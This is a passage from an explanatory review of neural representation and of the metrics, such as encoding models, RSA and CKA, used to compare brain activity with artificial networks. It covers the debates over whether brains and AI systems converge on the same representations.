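If *X* is 20 and *Y* is 10, the neurons fire at 15 and 5. As with neurons A and B, recovering either feature requires both rates, since their sum gives *X* and their difference gives *Y*. Hacohen and Vishne say that neuroscientists routinely treat a state like this as representing both features.

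Hacohen and Vishne think this creates a problem because representation is exclusive. A state that means "red or moving left" is correct when something green moves left, so it doesn't mean "red". One state can therefore have two contents only relative to two different things, much as a person could be legally married to one spouse in one country and a different spouse in another. On their view, biological functions can't play the part of the countries, because if a state has two functions, both exist in nature, and nothing in nature picks out one and leaves out the other. They conclude that researchers pick one out when they choose what to focus on, and so help to determine the content.

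The activity in the face patch could be wrong about whether a face is present but right about where the dark spots are even without a researcher, although this view makes that depend on which content a researcher considers. The sum and the difference are different quantities, and if one later neuron responded to the sum and another to the difference, each quantity would have its own content. In the same way, a point on a map can have the right longitude and the wrong latitude, regardless of which one someone checks.

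Hacohen and Vishne would answer that considering either quantity alone is already a choice. The person considering it does make a choice, but it doesn't follow that the relation between the quantity and the world depends on that choice. Their conclusion also concerns only representations as neuroscientists describe them, and leaves open whether thoughts have content of their own.

### Three ways neuroscience might fall short

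The claim that neuroscience cannot tell us what representations mean has at least three readings. The data may be missing, the methods may be the wrong kind, or there may be no determinate meaning to find.

Nobody has shown which features later brain areas extract from the firing of face cells, or what the animal does with the result. Researchers could show monkeys sockets, real faces and other objects with dark spots, and compare how later areas respond. They could also test whether a monkey tries to follow the "gaze" of a socket, or whether later areas cancel the early signal as a false alarm. A cancelled signal would suggest that the brain treats the firing as a claim about faces. But more data may not end the dispute. Lettvin and colleagues described the frog's fly-detecting cells in 1959, and no further measurement of the frog seems able to settle whether those cells represent "fly"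 or "small dark moving thing".

The second reading is plausible if Millikan and Shea are right that content depends on history. Recording from and stimulating a living monkey's cells could then never be enough, since a physical copy of the monkey would give the same results but have a different history. Researchers would also need other biological evidence about how the cells evolved and developed, and what monkeys use them for outside the laboratory. People who believe that the copy's cells would mean the same as the original's from the first moment should reject the premise that content depends on history.

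In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon summarise several papers that criticise the methods for other reasons. These critics agree that correlation is the wrong place to start, but disagree about what should replace it. John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that the evidence Pohl and colleagues ask for can equally be evidence of a "causal mediator", a state that passes on an effect without representing anything. They want evidence of how higher-level computations use the state. Kenneth Aizawa thinks researchers can infer representations as the best explanation of behaviour, without first finding activity that varies with the stimulus. Kevin Mitchell would start from what is good or bad for the organism.

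On the third reading, even complete data and better methods would leave the meaning open. A mild version is hard to deny. Shea can't choose between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and there may be no fact about whether a face cell represents a face or the front of a head. Heemskerk also accepts some indeterminacy, as long as the content is precise enough to test. Egan holds a stronger version, on which a neural state has no settled meaning until someone chooses a purpose.

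The success of neuroscience doesn't refute the stronger version. Richmond argues in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that talk of representation can help scientists even if it doesn't refer to a special relation between brain and world. Richmond's example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of the sun and moon. Treating its gears as representing the sky helps researchers work out what they do, whether or not the gears represent anything in a strict philosophical sense. Talk of face cells could be useful in the same way.

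But Egan's examples don't establish the stronger version either. They show that different questions about the frog have different answers, but each answer can still be objective. If the question is why monkeys have face cells, the answer probably involves faces, whoever asks. The results of silencing the patch fit this answer, so there is some reason to call the firing at the socket an error. The case for calling it an error would be weaker if later areas used the same signal just as much to find other round things with dark spots.

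## How similarity between brain and AI activity is measured

Neuroscientists can compare a brain with an artificial network without first settling what the activity in either one represents. They show both systems the same pictures or sentences and calculate a similarity score, which measures how closely the activity of the two corresponds. Researchers have taken high scores as evidence that a network processes pictures or language in a way similar to a brain. But they use several such scores, and each can be high for reasons that have little to do with how either system works.

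### Why neurons and units do not pair off

The most direct comparison would pair each neuron with a unit that responds to the same things. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) explain in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that this fails because two systems usually have different numbers of elements, and no element of one has a natural counterpart in the other. In one pair of prefrontal neurons, for example, the sum of the firing rates gives motion and the difference gives colour. A network with one unit for motion and one for colour would carry the same information, but neither unit would respond like either neuron.

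Even two brains don't match neuron for neuron, so it would be unreasonable to expect a network to match a brain more closely than another brain does. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) note in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* that one person's neocortex can have up to twice as many neurons as another's, and that the number of brain areas researchers can identify also varies.

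Similarity scores avoid the problem in two ways. Some measure how well a fitted rule predicts each neuron's activity from the activations of many units. Others compare which stimuli produce similar patterns of activity within each system.

### Predicting neural activity from a network

The current practice goes back to 2014, when Yamins and colleagues predicted the firing of neurons in monkey inferotemporal cortex from the units of image-recognition networks. Networks that were better at recognising objects tended to predict this firing better. In 2018 Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, which ranks networks by how well they predict recordings from visual areas and behaviour in object-recognition tasks.

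The method is an encoding model with the network's activations as its features. For each neuron or voxel, the predicted response to a stimulus is

*ŷ* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the activations of the *n* units in a layer. Researchers choose the weights *w* on training data, usually by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² + λΣ*w*²

Here *y* is the recorded response. The first sum runs over the training stimuli and the second over the weights. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for a layer with many units to fit noise in the training data. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

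Researchers then test the predictions on new stimuli. *Improve Language Model and Brain Alignment via Associative Memory* (2025) defines the score as the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, use the share of variance explained:

*R*² = 1 − (mean squared error of the model) / (mean squared error of always guessing the training average)

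Suppose a neuron fires at 10, 20, 30 and 40 spikes per second to four test pictures, and a model predicts 15, 20, 30 and 35. The neuron's average in the training data was 25. The model's mean squared error is 12.5, and guessing 25 every time gives 125, so *R*² is 1 − 12.5/125 = 0.90. The correlation is higher, at 0.99, because it doesn't penalize the model's predictions for being too close to the average. A model that does worse than guessing the average gets a negative *R*².

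### Comparing distances by hand

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, needs no fitted weights. Researchers calculate how far apart each pair of stimuli is in one system's activity, do the same for the other system, and correlate the two lists of distances. In symbols,

RSA = ρ(*D*ᵇʳᵃⁱⁿ, *D*ⁿᵉᵗʷᵒʳᵏ)

where each *D* is a list with one distance per pair of stimuli, and ρ is usually a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. The two systems can therefore have different numbers of elements and different units of measurement. In this invented example, a brain area has three neurons and a network layer has two units.

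| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's face | 30 | 10 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Man's face | 28 | 12 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Dog's face | 20 | 15 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| House | 5 | 12 | 30 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The simplest distance is the sum of the differences. For the woman and the man, the neurons differ by 2, 2 and 0, so the distance is 4, and the units differ by 0.1 and 0, so the distance is 0.1. The next table gives all six distances and their ranks, with 1 for the smallest.

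| Pair | Brain distance (rank) | Network distance (rank) | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman and man | 4 (1) | 0.1 (1) | 0 |
| Man and dog | 16 (2) | 0.9 (3) | 1 |
| Woman and dog | 20 (3) | 1.0 (4) | 1 |
| Dog and house | 38 (4) | 0.6 (2) | 4 |
| Man and house | 48 (5) | 1.5 (5) | 0 |
| Woman and house | 52 (6) | 1.6 (6) | 0 |

For *m* pairs, the rank correlation is 1 − 6*S*/(*m*(*m*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the last column. That gives 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. The score is high even though the dog is closer to the human faces than to the house in the brain area, but closest to the house in the network.

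Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares whole patterns without fitting weights. Its linear version, as Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, give it, is

CKA = ‖**X**ᵀ**Y**‖² / (‖**X**ᵀ**X**‖ ‖**Y**ᵀ**Y**‖)

**X** is the table of firing rates, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each neuron, after subtracting each column's average. **Y** is the same table for the units. The bars mean squaring every entry, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Each entry of **X**ᵀ**Y** measures how much one neuron and one unit vary together, and the top of the fraction is the sum of the squares of these entries. The bottom scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. With a single neuron and a single unit, CKA is their squared correlation. CKA is 0.89 for the four pictures above.

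With the standard geometric distance, RSA and CKA scores stay the same if someone rotates the space of activity, which mixes the neurons together but preserves every distance. Linear prediction scores stay the same under rotation and also under stretching, because a large weight can amplify a faint signal in the network. A feature of the network can therefore predict a neuron well even if it hardly affects the distances between the network's activity patterns.

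### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could get, given how much a neuron's response varies when the same picture is shown repeatedly. For the face cells that Chang and Tsao recorded, the ceiling was about 71% of the variance. Their axis model explained 57% of the variance, which is 80% of the ceiling.

*Improve Language Model and Brain Alignment via Associative Memory* calculates another kind of ceiling by predicting some people's brain activity from other people's. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, argue that calling this a noise ceiling is misleading, because two brains may compute the same thing through patterns that no linear rule can convert into each other. Suppose 60% of a voxel's variance repeats when the same person hears a story again, but other people's brains predict only 20%. A model that also predicts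 20% reaches the between-person ceiling but misses two-thirds of the variance that repeats, some of which may be important to the computation.

A repeatable signal can also be uninteresting. Feghhi and colleagues cite a finding that the fMRI signal ramps up at the start of a story. If the ramp occurs every time the story is repeated, it counts as explainable variance, and a model that predicts it can score higher even if it predicts no response to the words.

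### How flexible the mapping should be

The score depends on the rule used to convert one system's activity into the other's. A strict rule might pair single units with single neurons. A very flexible rule might itself be a large neural network, which could do much of the computation that researchers then credit to the AI model. Ridge regression is between the two in flexibility.

Thobani and colleagues propose choosing which mappings to allow by comparing animals with one another. They look for the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one animal's brain activity from another's as accurately as possible, then use that set to compare a network with a brain. A good set should give high scores for the same brain area in two animals and low scores for different areas.

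Thobani and colleagues first tried this on artificial "animals", copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Linear regression predicted one copy's activations from another's only moderately well, because each unit applies a simple function to its total input, and this function disturbed an almost linear relationship between the total inputs in the two copies. They therefore undid the function, applied a linear mapping and then applied the function again. This predicted the activations much better and distinguished the network's layers better. A seven-layer network used as the mapping predicted about as well but was worse at telling layers apart.

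The methods ranked in a similar order on recordings from 31 mice. Soft matching, a strict method that pairs individual neurons but allows for populations of different sizes, predicted worst. Linear regression did better, and an approximate version of the new method did better still. In fMRI data from people looking at 1,000 pictures, ridge regression performed best. Soft matching was also worse at distinguishing brain areas. It gave low scores even to the same area in two people, so a low score was poor evidence that two areas differed.

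Thobani and colleagues also apply the mapping in both directions, because it should work between any two animals. A network that contained everything in the brain area plus a thousand irrelevant features would predict the brain perfectly, but the brain could not predict the irrelevant features. Some networks are trained in a way that encourages neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons in visual cortex do. These networks scored much better than ordinary ones when the brain was used to predict the networks, but the two kinds hardly differed when the networks were used to predict the brain. Thobani and colleagues plan to check how much recording only a sample of an animal's neurons impairs predictions from the brain to the networks.

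### When a score misses half of the computation

An inter-animal standard still rests on the assumption that a signal matters in proportion to how much of the activity it explains. Lampinen and colleagues describe experiments from 2024 that tested this assumption in small networks whose computations the researchers knew.

Researchers trained a network to compute two features of a string of zeros and ones. The easy feature was a linear function of the input, and the hard one was highly nonlinear, like the rule "exactly one of these two digits is a 1", which no weighted sum can capture. After training, the network computed both features perfectly on new inputs. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in activations and the hard one only about 5%. Even most of the units that carried information about the hard feature responded more to the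 easy one.

When Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare this network with others, it looked very similar to a network trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. An invented example shows how this happens. Each feature is either on or off, which makes four inputs. In the network that computes both features, switching the easy one moves the activity by 10, and switching the hard one moves it by 3 in a perpendicular direction. The easy feature therefore produces about 11 times as much variance in the activity as the hard one.

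| What differs between two inputs | Distance, network that does both | Distance, easy task only | Distance, hard task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard feature | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Easy feature | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both features | 10.4 | 10 | 10 |

By ordinary correlation, the first network's distances correlate at 0.999 with the easy-only network's distances but at −0.45 with the hard-only network's, even though the first network also does the hard task. Its output layer needs only a larger weight to use the fainter signal.

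In a more surprising comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs than like other networks trained on the same hard tasks. One reason is that networks can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which arrange the inputs differently. Another is that networks usually learn easy features first and represent them more strongly. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap.

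If brains have the same bias, it would also affect prediction scores. In a brain area where one feature explained half the variance and another explained a twentieth, a model that computed only the first would score ten times as high as a model that computed only the second. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this may help explain why very different network designs get similar brain scores. Researchers don't know whether brains have such biases. Interventions would help less than one might expect, because researchers usually use the same variance-based methods to choose which activity to change.

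Lampinen and colleagues also give a more extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version of one such scheme encrypts a 0 or a 1 by adding a small even number and a multiple of the secret key, 101. For example, 1 might become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and 0 might become 0 + 10 + 404 = 414. To decrypt, you divide by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0).

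The computer multiplies the encrypted numbers without the key and gets 295,596. Dividing this by 101 leaves a remainder of 70, which is even, so the answer is 0, as it should be for 1 × 0. But 1 could also have been encrypted as 409, which is much closer to 414, an encrypted 0, than to 714, another encrypted 1. The distances between encrypted numbers therefore don't indicate which ones mean the same, and RSA would not detect the digits the computer was multiplying.

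The encryption example shows that a system's computations need not be visible in the arrangement of its activity. Nobody suggests that brains encrypt their activity, and Lampinen and colleagues point out that this kind of encryption is too slow for many practical uses. The need to compute quickly may be one reason brains and networks use simpler formats.

### What language models were predicting

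A score can also be too high. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models on recordings from people who were reading or listening to language. The best, GPT2-XL, explained 100% of the explainable variance in one dataset, and models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the brain recordings better. The researchers concluded that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. But untrained models with random weights also predicted the recordings fairly well.

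Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the three datasets, focusing mostly on one where people read short passages in an fMRI scanner. The earlier study had randomly split individual sentences between the training and test sets, so sentences from one passage often ended up in both. This is a problem because brain activity changes slowly. If a voxel's signal is around 50 throughout one passage and 30 throughout another, a model can predict the signal for a test sentence just from which passage the sentence belongs to.

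To measure the effect, they built a model that contained no information about language. It gave similar patterns to sentences from the same passage and unrelated patterns to sentences from different passages. With the random split, this model beat GPT2-XL. It also accounted for 81.5% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in one of the dataset's two experiments and 62.7% in the other.

Feghhi and colleagues then held out whole passages, which makes the trick useless, and asked what the language model was still predicting. They calculated the share that simpler features could account for:

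share = 1 − (*R*² of both together − *R*² of the simple features) / *R*² of the language model

Suppose the language model explains 4% of the variance, the simple features explain 3.4%, and both together explain 4.2%. The model then adds 0.8 percentage points to what the simple features explain, so the simple features account for 1 − 0.8/4, or 80%, of what the model explains. In the real data, sentence length and the sentence's position in the passage accounted for essentially all of what the untrained GPT2-XL explained. For the trained model, these two features and word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for a word's meaning regardless of context) accounted for 81% in one experiment and 90% in the other. The trained model explained only 3 to 4% of the variance.

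A follow-up paper, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi et al., 2026), tested many more models. With whole passages or stories held out, the language-free model scored zero and GPT2-XL scored significantly higher, so GPT2-XL's score was not entirely spurious. But in two of the three datasets, the layers that had predicted best with the random split tended to predict worst with this one. Models that read only from left to right, as GPT2-XL does, no longer had a consistent advantage over models that also use later words. Language models always predicted better than word embeddings alone, but this advantage doesn't have to come from understanding words in context, since many language models also carry information about a word's position.

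In *Open reviews* (2025), Samuel Nastase, who uses language models to study the brain, reviewed a 2025 preprint of the follow-up. He agreed that the random splits were a mistake but warned against judging the whole field by the correction. Most of the other studies he checked had held out continuous stretches of data. He also noted that the three datasets have only five to ten people each and that two use short, artificial material. Caucheteux and King found the link between next-word prediction and brain prediction in fMRI recordings from about 100 people. Hadidi and colleagues also write that many studies avoid these problems.

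The most negative result comes from a preprint by Jia (2026), *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, which combined several tests on existing recordings. A language model had to predict brain activity better than a set of control models, reproduce the relationships between brain areas, and come close to the similarity found between brains. None of the 146 combined results passed, although comparisons between one person's repeated recordings passed the test of relationships between brain areas. However, the raw correlation between predicted and recorded activity was positive in only 35 of 414 cases. Because the models hardly predicted the data, these results can't show much about cases where models predict well.

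### Different scores, different stimuli

Which networks appear alike can depend on the similarity score used. Wu and colleagues compared 35 image-recognition networks and tested how well each score separated them by design or training method. The separation, measured as *d*′, was 3.95 for RSA and 3.91 for CKA, but 2.09 for linear prediction. These results don't necessarily conflict, because networks of different kinds may contain much the same information, which linear prediction picks up, but arrange it differently.

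The results on brain data are harder to reconcile. Wu and colleagues analysed responses to the same 1,000 pictures as Thobani and colleagues, and found that flexible linear mappings were worse than strict ones at telling brain areas apart. Thobani and colleagues found that ridge regression, a flexible linear mapping, was better than soft matching, which is stricter. One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues fitted the linear mapping without a penalty on large weights, which works badly when there are many voxels and few pictures. The two teams also used different measures of how well the areas were separated.

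Khaous and Wisniewski argue that the choice of stimuli matters more than the choice of score. In the hand-worked example, the RSA score for four pictures was 0.83. Removing the picture of the dog raises it to 1, while removing the picture of the woman instead lowers it to 0.5.

Khaous and Wisniewski tested the argument on speech, because phoneticians can measure independently how vowels relate to one another. Two resonances of the vocal tract give each vowel a position on a plane. They used RSA to compare distances on this plane with distances in 27 sets of features, across 15 languages. The feature sets ranged from trained speech networks to simple descriptions of the sound. Trained networks typically scored 0.90, but simple descriptions of the sound scored 0.85 and even untrained networks scored 0.50.

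Estimates of the trained networks' advantage over the simple descriptions differed by 0.146 on average between two random sets of five English vowel categories, while the advantage itself was only 0.0545. Using more categories did not change the average advantage, but it made the ranking of the networks more stable. The rankings of all 27 correlated at 0.54 between two random sets of five categories and at 0.97 between two sets of 20.

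RSA, CKA and a third score ranked the 27 networks similarly. But when Khaous and Wisniewski considered only the 16 trained networks and simple English descriptions, the correlation between two of the scores fell as low as 0.64. So the choice of score can matter too, especially when comparing good models. The experiment used no brain data, and nobody has yet measured how large the effect is for pictures and neurons. But experiments with pictures and neurons involve the same decision, because the experimenter always chooses which pictures to show and whether to average them into categories.

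### What a high score rules out

A high score on properly held-out data still excludes some possibilities, because a linear mapping can't supply information that the network's activations lack. If a network predicts a neuron's responses to new pictures well and simpler features don't, the network contains information that those features miss and that is related to what drives the neuron. Vinken and colleagues used this reasoning to rule out colour and simple shape as explanations of face cells' tuning. Lampinen and colleagues also accept that shared easy features are real. Their two-task network looked like the easy-only network because both computed the easy feature, which affected both networks' behaviour.

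Defenders of comparisons between language models and brains have tested other explanations for the similarity. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) found that correlations between models and fMRI activity remained after reducing the number of dimensions, so they were not just due to the large number of features. The correlations also appeared only for models trained on human language. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compared the order of a model's layers with the order in which brain responses to a word unfold. The match improved with larger models and longer context, and word predictability did not fully explain it.

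The controls determine which explanations a score rules out. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) lists many of the controls in the table, and the others come from the studies above.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Hold out whole passages or stories | Whether slow changes in brain activity explain the score |
| Use word timing, word rate and position alone | Whether the model predicts more than the pace and layout of the material |
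| Use random features, as many as the model has | Whether any large set of features would do as well |
| Shift the model's activations in time | Whether the match depends on the right moment |
| Shuffle the order of the words | Whether word order adds anything to the words themselves |
| Use an untrained network | Whether training matters |

Even with all of these controls, the score is harder to interpret for language than for vision. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that researchers already knew the order of the main visual areas, so they could check whether early layers of a network correspond to early areas and late layers to late ones. The stages of language processing in the brain are much less clear, so there is no agreed standard for a successful match.

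*Only Brains Align with Brains* applies a harder test to vision networks. It measures how similar a brain region is to each of the other regions, and this profile of similarities is very stable from person to person. A network layer that matches the region should have the same profile. Even top-ranked networks often failed this test, and networks with nearly equal scores on a single region differed sharply in how well they reproduced its profile.

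## Whether brains and AI systems arrive at the same representations

Networks with very different designs often get similar scores when researchers compare them with the same brain. The scores may be too coarse to distinguish the networks. But some researchers think the networks are becoming more alike, and that brains are like them too. They claim that any systems that learn enough about the same world, and can do enough different things in it, will come to represent it in much the same way. To count as alike in this sense, two systems need only treat the same things as similar and the same things as different.

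### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In the best-known version of the claim, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences are like the shadows, and networks trained on either are supposed to recover the same facts about the real world.

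Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. They then compared vision networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the pictures that the vision network placed closest to it, and for its caption, the captions that the language model placed closest. They counted how many pictures in the first list had their captions in the second. Language models that were better at predicting text produced lists that matched those of the vision networks more closely.

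The agreement score still reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, so fewer than two items in lists of ten matched on average. Chance would give about 0.01 with 1,024 pictures. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

They suggest three reasons why networks might converge:

- Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves networks less room to differ.
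- If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it.
- Networks tend to find simple solutions that fit their data, and this tendency may grow with size.

The first reason could also apply to brains, which have to use the same sights and sounds for many tasks. Huh and colleagues cite earlier comparisons with brains as support, but their own experiments used only artificial networks.

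They also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world made up of separate events. Each sensor turns every event into exactly one observation, and no two events look the same to it. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. Under these conditions, the similarity it assigns to two observations *a* and *b* approaches, up to a constant,

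PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Suppose cups and kettles each appear in 10% of scenes, and appear together in 4%. By chance, they would appear together in 1%, so they occur together four times as often as expected. If each object has exactly one picture and one word, the words occur together as often as the pictures do. A network trained on the words and a network trained on the pictures should then learn the same similarities between objects.

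Real sensors lose information, so the argument does not hold for them. The caption "cup" leaves out the cup's colour, and no photograph shows that somebody believes in free speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and expect systems to converge only as far as their inputs carry the same information. Consistent with this, they found that more detailed captions made language models' representations more similar to those of vision networks.

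Critics also question what the networks are supposed to converge on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align but objects that a statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues define it, is not itself a representation. Huh and colleagues could answer that networks converge on a representation of those statistics. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the harder objection that the hypothesis does not specify what the shared patterns represent. Two networks might agree because both have learned the habits of photographers, and the agreement alone would not reveal this. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the activity patterns depend on the inputs chosen for the comparison as well as on the networks, so the networks' abilities are unlikely to explain all of the alignment.

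### The Aristotelian view

Larger networks may also look more alike just because they are larger. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways this happens. When a layer has many units and researchers test it with few pictures, scores such as CKA are well above zero even for random numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600.

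To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues use the same kind of control as the one for reconstructed pictures. They shuffle one network's pictures and repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

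or zero if the score is below τ. In this invented example, the raw score nearly doubles with size, but the calibrated score does not change.

| | Raw score | τ | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Large networks | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, following the procedure of Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found that similarity did not rise systematically with model size after the correction. The correlation between shared-nearest-neighbour scores and ability stayed near 0.85.

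The remaining convergence was therefore in which things are neighbours. Two networks might both place a spaniel closest to other dogs but differ in whether cats or wolves come next, and by how much. Distances did not match even among close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations between things. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours, but the reverse does not follow.

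This is a much weaker kind of convergence than the Platonic hypothesis suggests. Gröger and colleagues also tested only artificial networks. Comparisons with brains often involve the same search for the best layer, so they need a similar correction.

### The Umwelt hypothesis

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the similarities. "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red. On this hypothesis, a system represents what it needs, given its senses, body, goals, energy supply and surroundings. An artificial network also has an Umwelt, set by its design, training data and objective. Two systems develop similar representations where these constraints overlap.

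The two hypotheses imply different explanations for the differences between systems. If every capable system is approaching one best representation, the remaining differences should be errors peculiar to each system. Bosch and colleagues argue that many differences are systematic and useful. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, while people have three, and some migrating birds detect the Earth's magnetic field. Learning to read, or spending a childhood playing *Pokémon*, can give a person brain regions with specialised responses that other people lack. Image-recognition networks tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape.

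Huh and colleagues exclude from the Platonic hypothesis systems that receive different information and systems built for a narrow purpose, so much of the evidence from animals does not count against it. A bee differs from a person in both respects. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bee with a larger brain and more experience would still not acquire human representations, but nobody can test this. It is more informative to compare people with networks that receive the same pictures and are also good at many visual tasks.

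Bosch and colleagues' strongest point is that the networks researchers have tested may resemble human brains because they all share a human Umwelt. People took the photographs, named the categories and chose network designs partly inspired by the visual cortex. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in how researchers develop AI. But a weakness of the Umwelt hypothesis is that, unless researchers say beforehand which constraints matter, they could attribute almost any similarity to shared constraints and almost any difference to different ones. Bosch and colleagues also allow that some representations may be universal, such as those of solid obstacles, which an animal can detect by sight, touch or echo.

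### Whether better vision models match the brain better

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) draws a testable prediction from the Platonic hypothesis. If brains share the representation that networks are approaching, networks should match brains better when they are larger, trained on more tasks, or trained on several kinds of input.

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, tested the effect of size by training versions of DINOv3, a vision network that learns from unlabeled pictures, from scratch. They compared the versions with fMRI from eight people and with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields many times a second, from four others. Versions with more training predicted brain activity better, as did larger versions, though the effect of size was small. The average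 correlation with fMRI was 0.096 for a version with 21 million weights and 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. Training had a larger effect, raising the average from 0.03 in an untrained network to 0.09.

That small gain is compatible with a plateau. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found that as networks and datasets grew, the networks' behaviour kept becoming more like that of primates, but the match with neural activity levelled off.

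Other results show that more accurate networks can match the brain less well. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) plotted how well networks predict neurons in monkey inferotemporal cortex against their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The match improved until accuracy reached about 70%, when the best networks explained around half of the variance in firing, and then declined. In a second set of recordings, a 2023 network that outperformed people on a version of ImageNet predicted neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

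Linsley and colleagues think the most accurate networks have learned to use different clues from people. In an online game, people marked the parts of each picture that helped them to recognise the object. The network that best matched their choices captured about half of the variance, and more accurate networks matched less well. Some relied on backgrounds or watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to rely on the parts people had marked, the networks also predicted the neurons better. This suggests that the clues networks use affect how closely they resemble brains, and that accuracy does not itself reduce the resemblance.

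The studies by Raugel, Linsley and their colleagues do not directly contradict each other. Raugel and colleagues changed the size of one network while keeping its training method fixed, and they used coarse recordings from people. Linsley and colleagues compared hundreds of networks that differed in many ways, and they used spikes from monkeys. Together, the studies give little support to the idea that networks reliably become more like brains as they become more capable.

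### Agreement about which pictures are difficult

A general similarity score counts all the activity, including activity irrelevant to a task. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) looked only at the activity that separates two categories, such as animals and boats. The researchers fitted a linear classifier to the activity of each brain or network. The classifier's weighted sum of the activity for a picture is the decision variable, and a picture is harder to classify when this sum is closer to the classifier's threshold.

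Two equally accurate systems can differ in which pictures are difficult for them. In this invented example, any positive number means "animal", so all three systems classify all four animals correctly.

| Picture of an animal | Monkey | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Fourth | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The monkey's decision variables correlate at 1 with the first network's and at −1 with the second's.

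Qian and colleagues used recordings from inferotemporal cortex and V4, an earlier area in the visual pathway, in two macaques that had seen 3,200 pictures in eight categories. After a correction for noise, the monkeys' decision variables correlated at 0.57 with each other. Across 43 networks trained on ImageNet, the average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29. The more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the lower its correlation tended to be (*r* = −0.70). Networks trained on larger datasets did no better, with an average of 0.24.

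The most telling result came from networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes designed to fool a network. These networks correlated at 0.69 with one another but at only 0.27 with the monkeys. They had converged on a solution that the monkeys did not share, which fits the Umwelt hypothesis better than the idea that the remaining differences are errors specific to each system.

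However, the monkeys only looked at the pictures and made no decisions. The decision variable is what an ideal linear decoder would compute from 100 neurons per animal, and the monkeys' brains may use something else. Qian and colleagues also compared both visual areas with each network's last layer before the output, although V4 might resemble an earlier layer more. With only two monkeys, it is also hard to know how much monkeys normally differ from each other.

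### Pictures that only the network confuses

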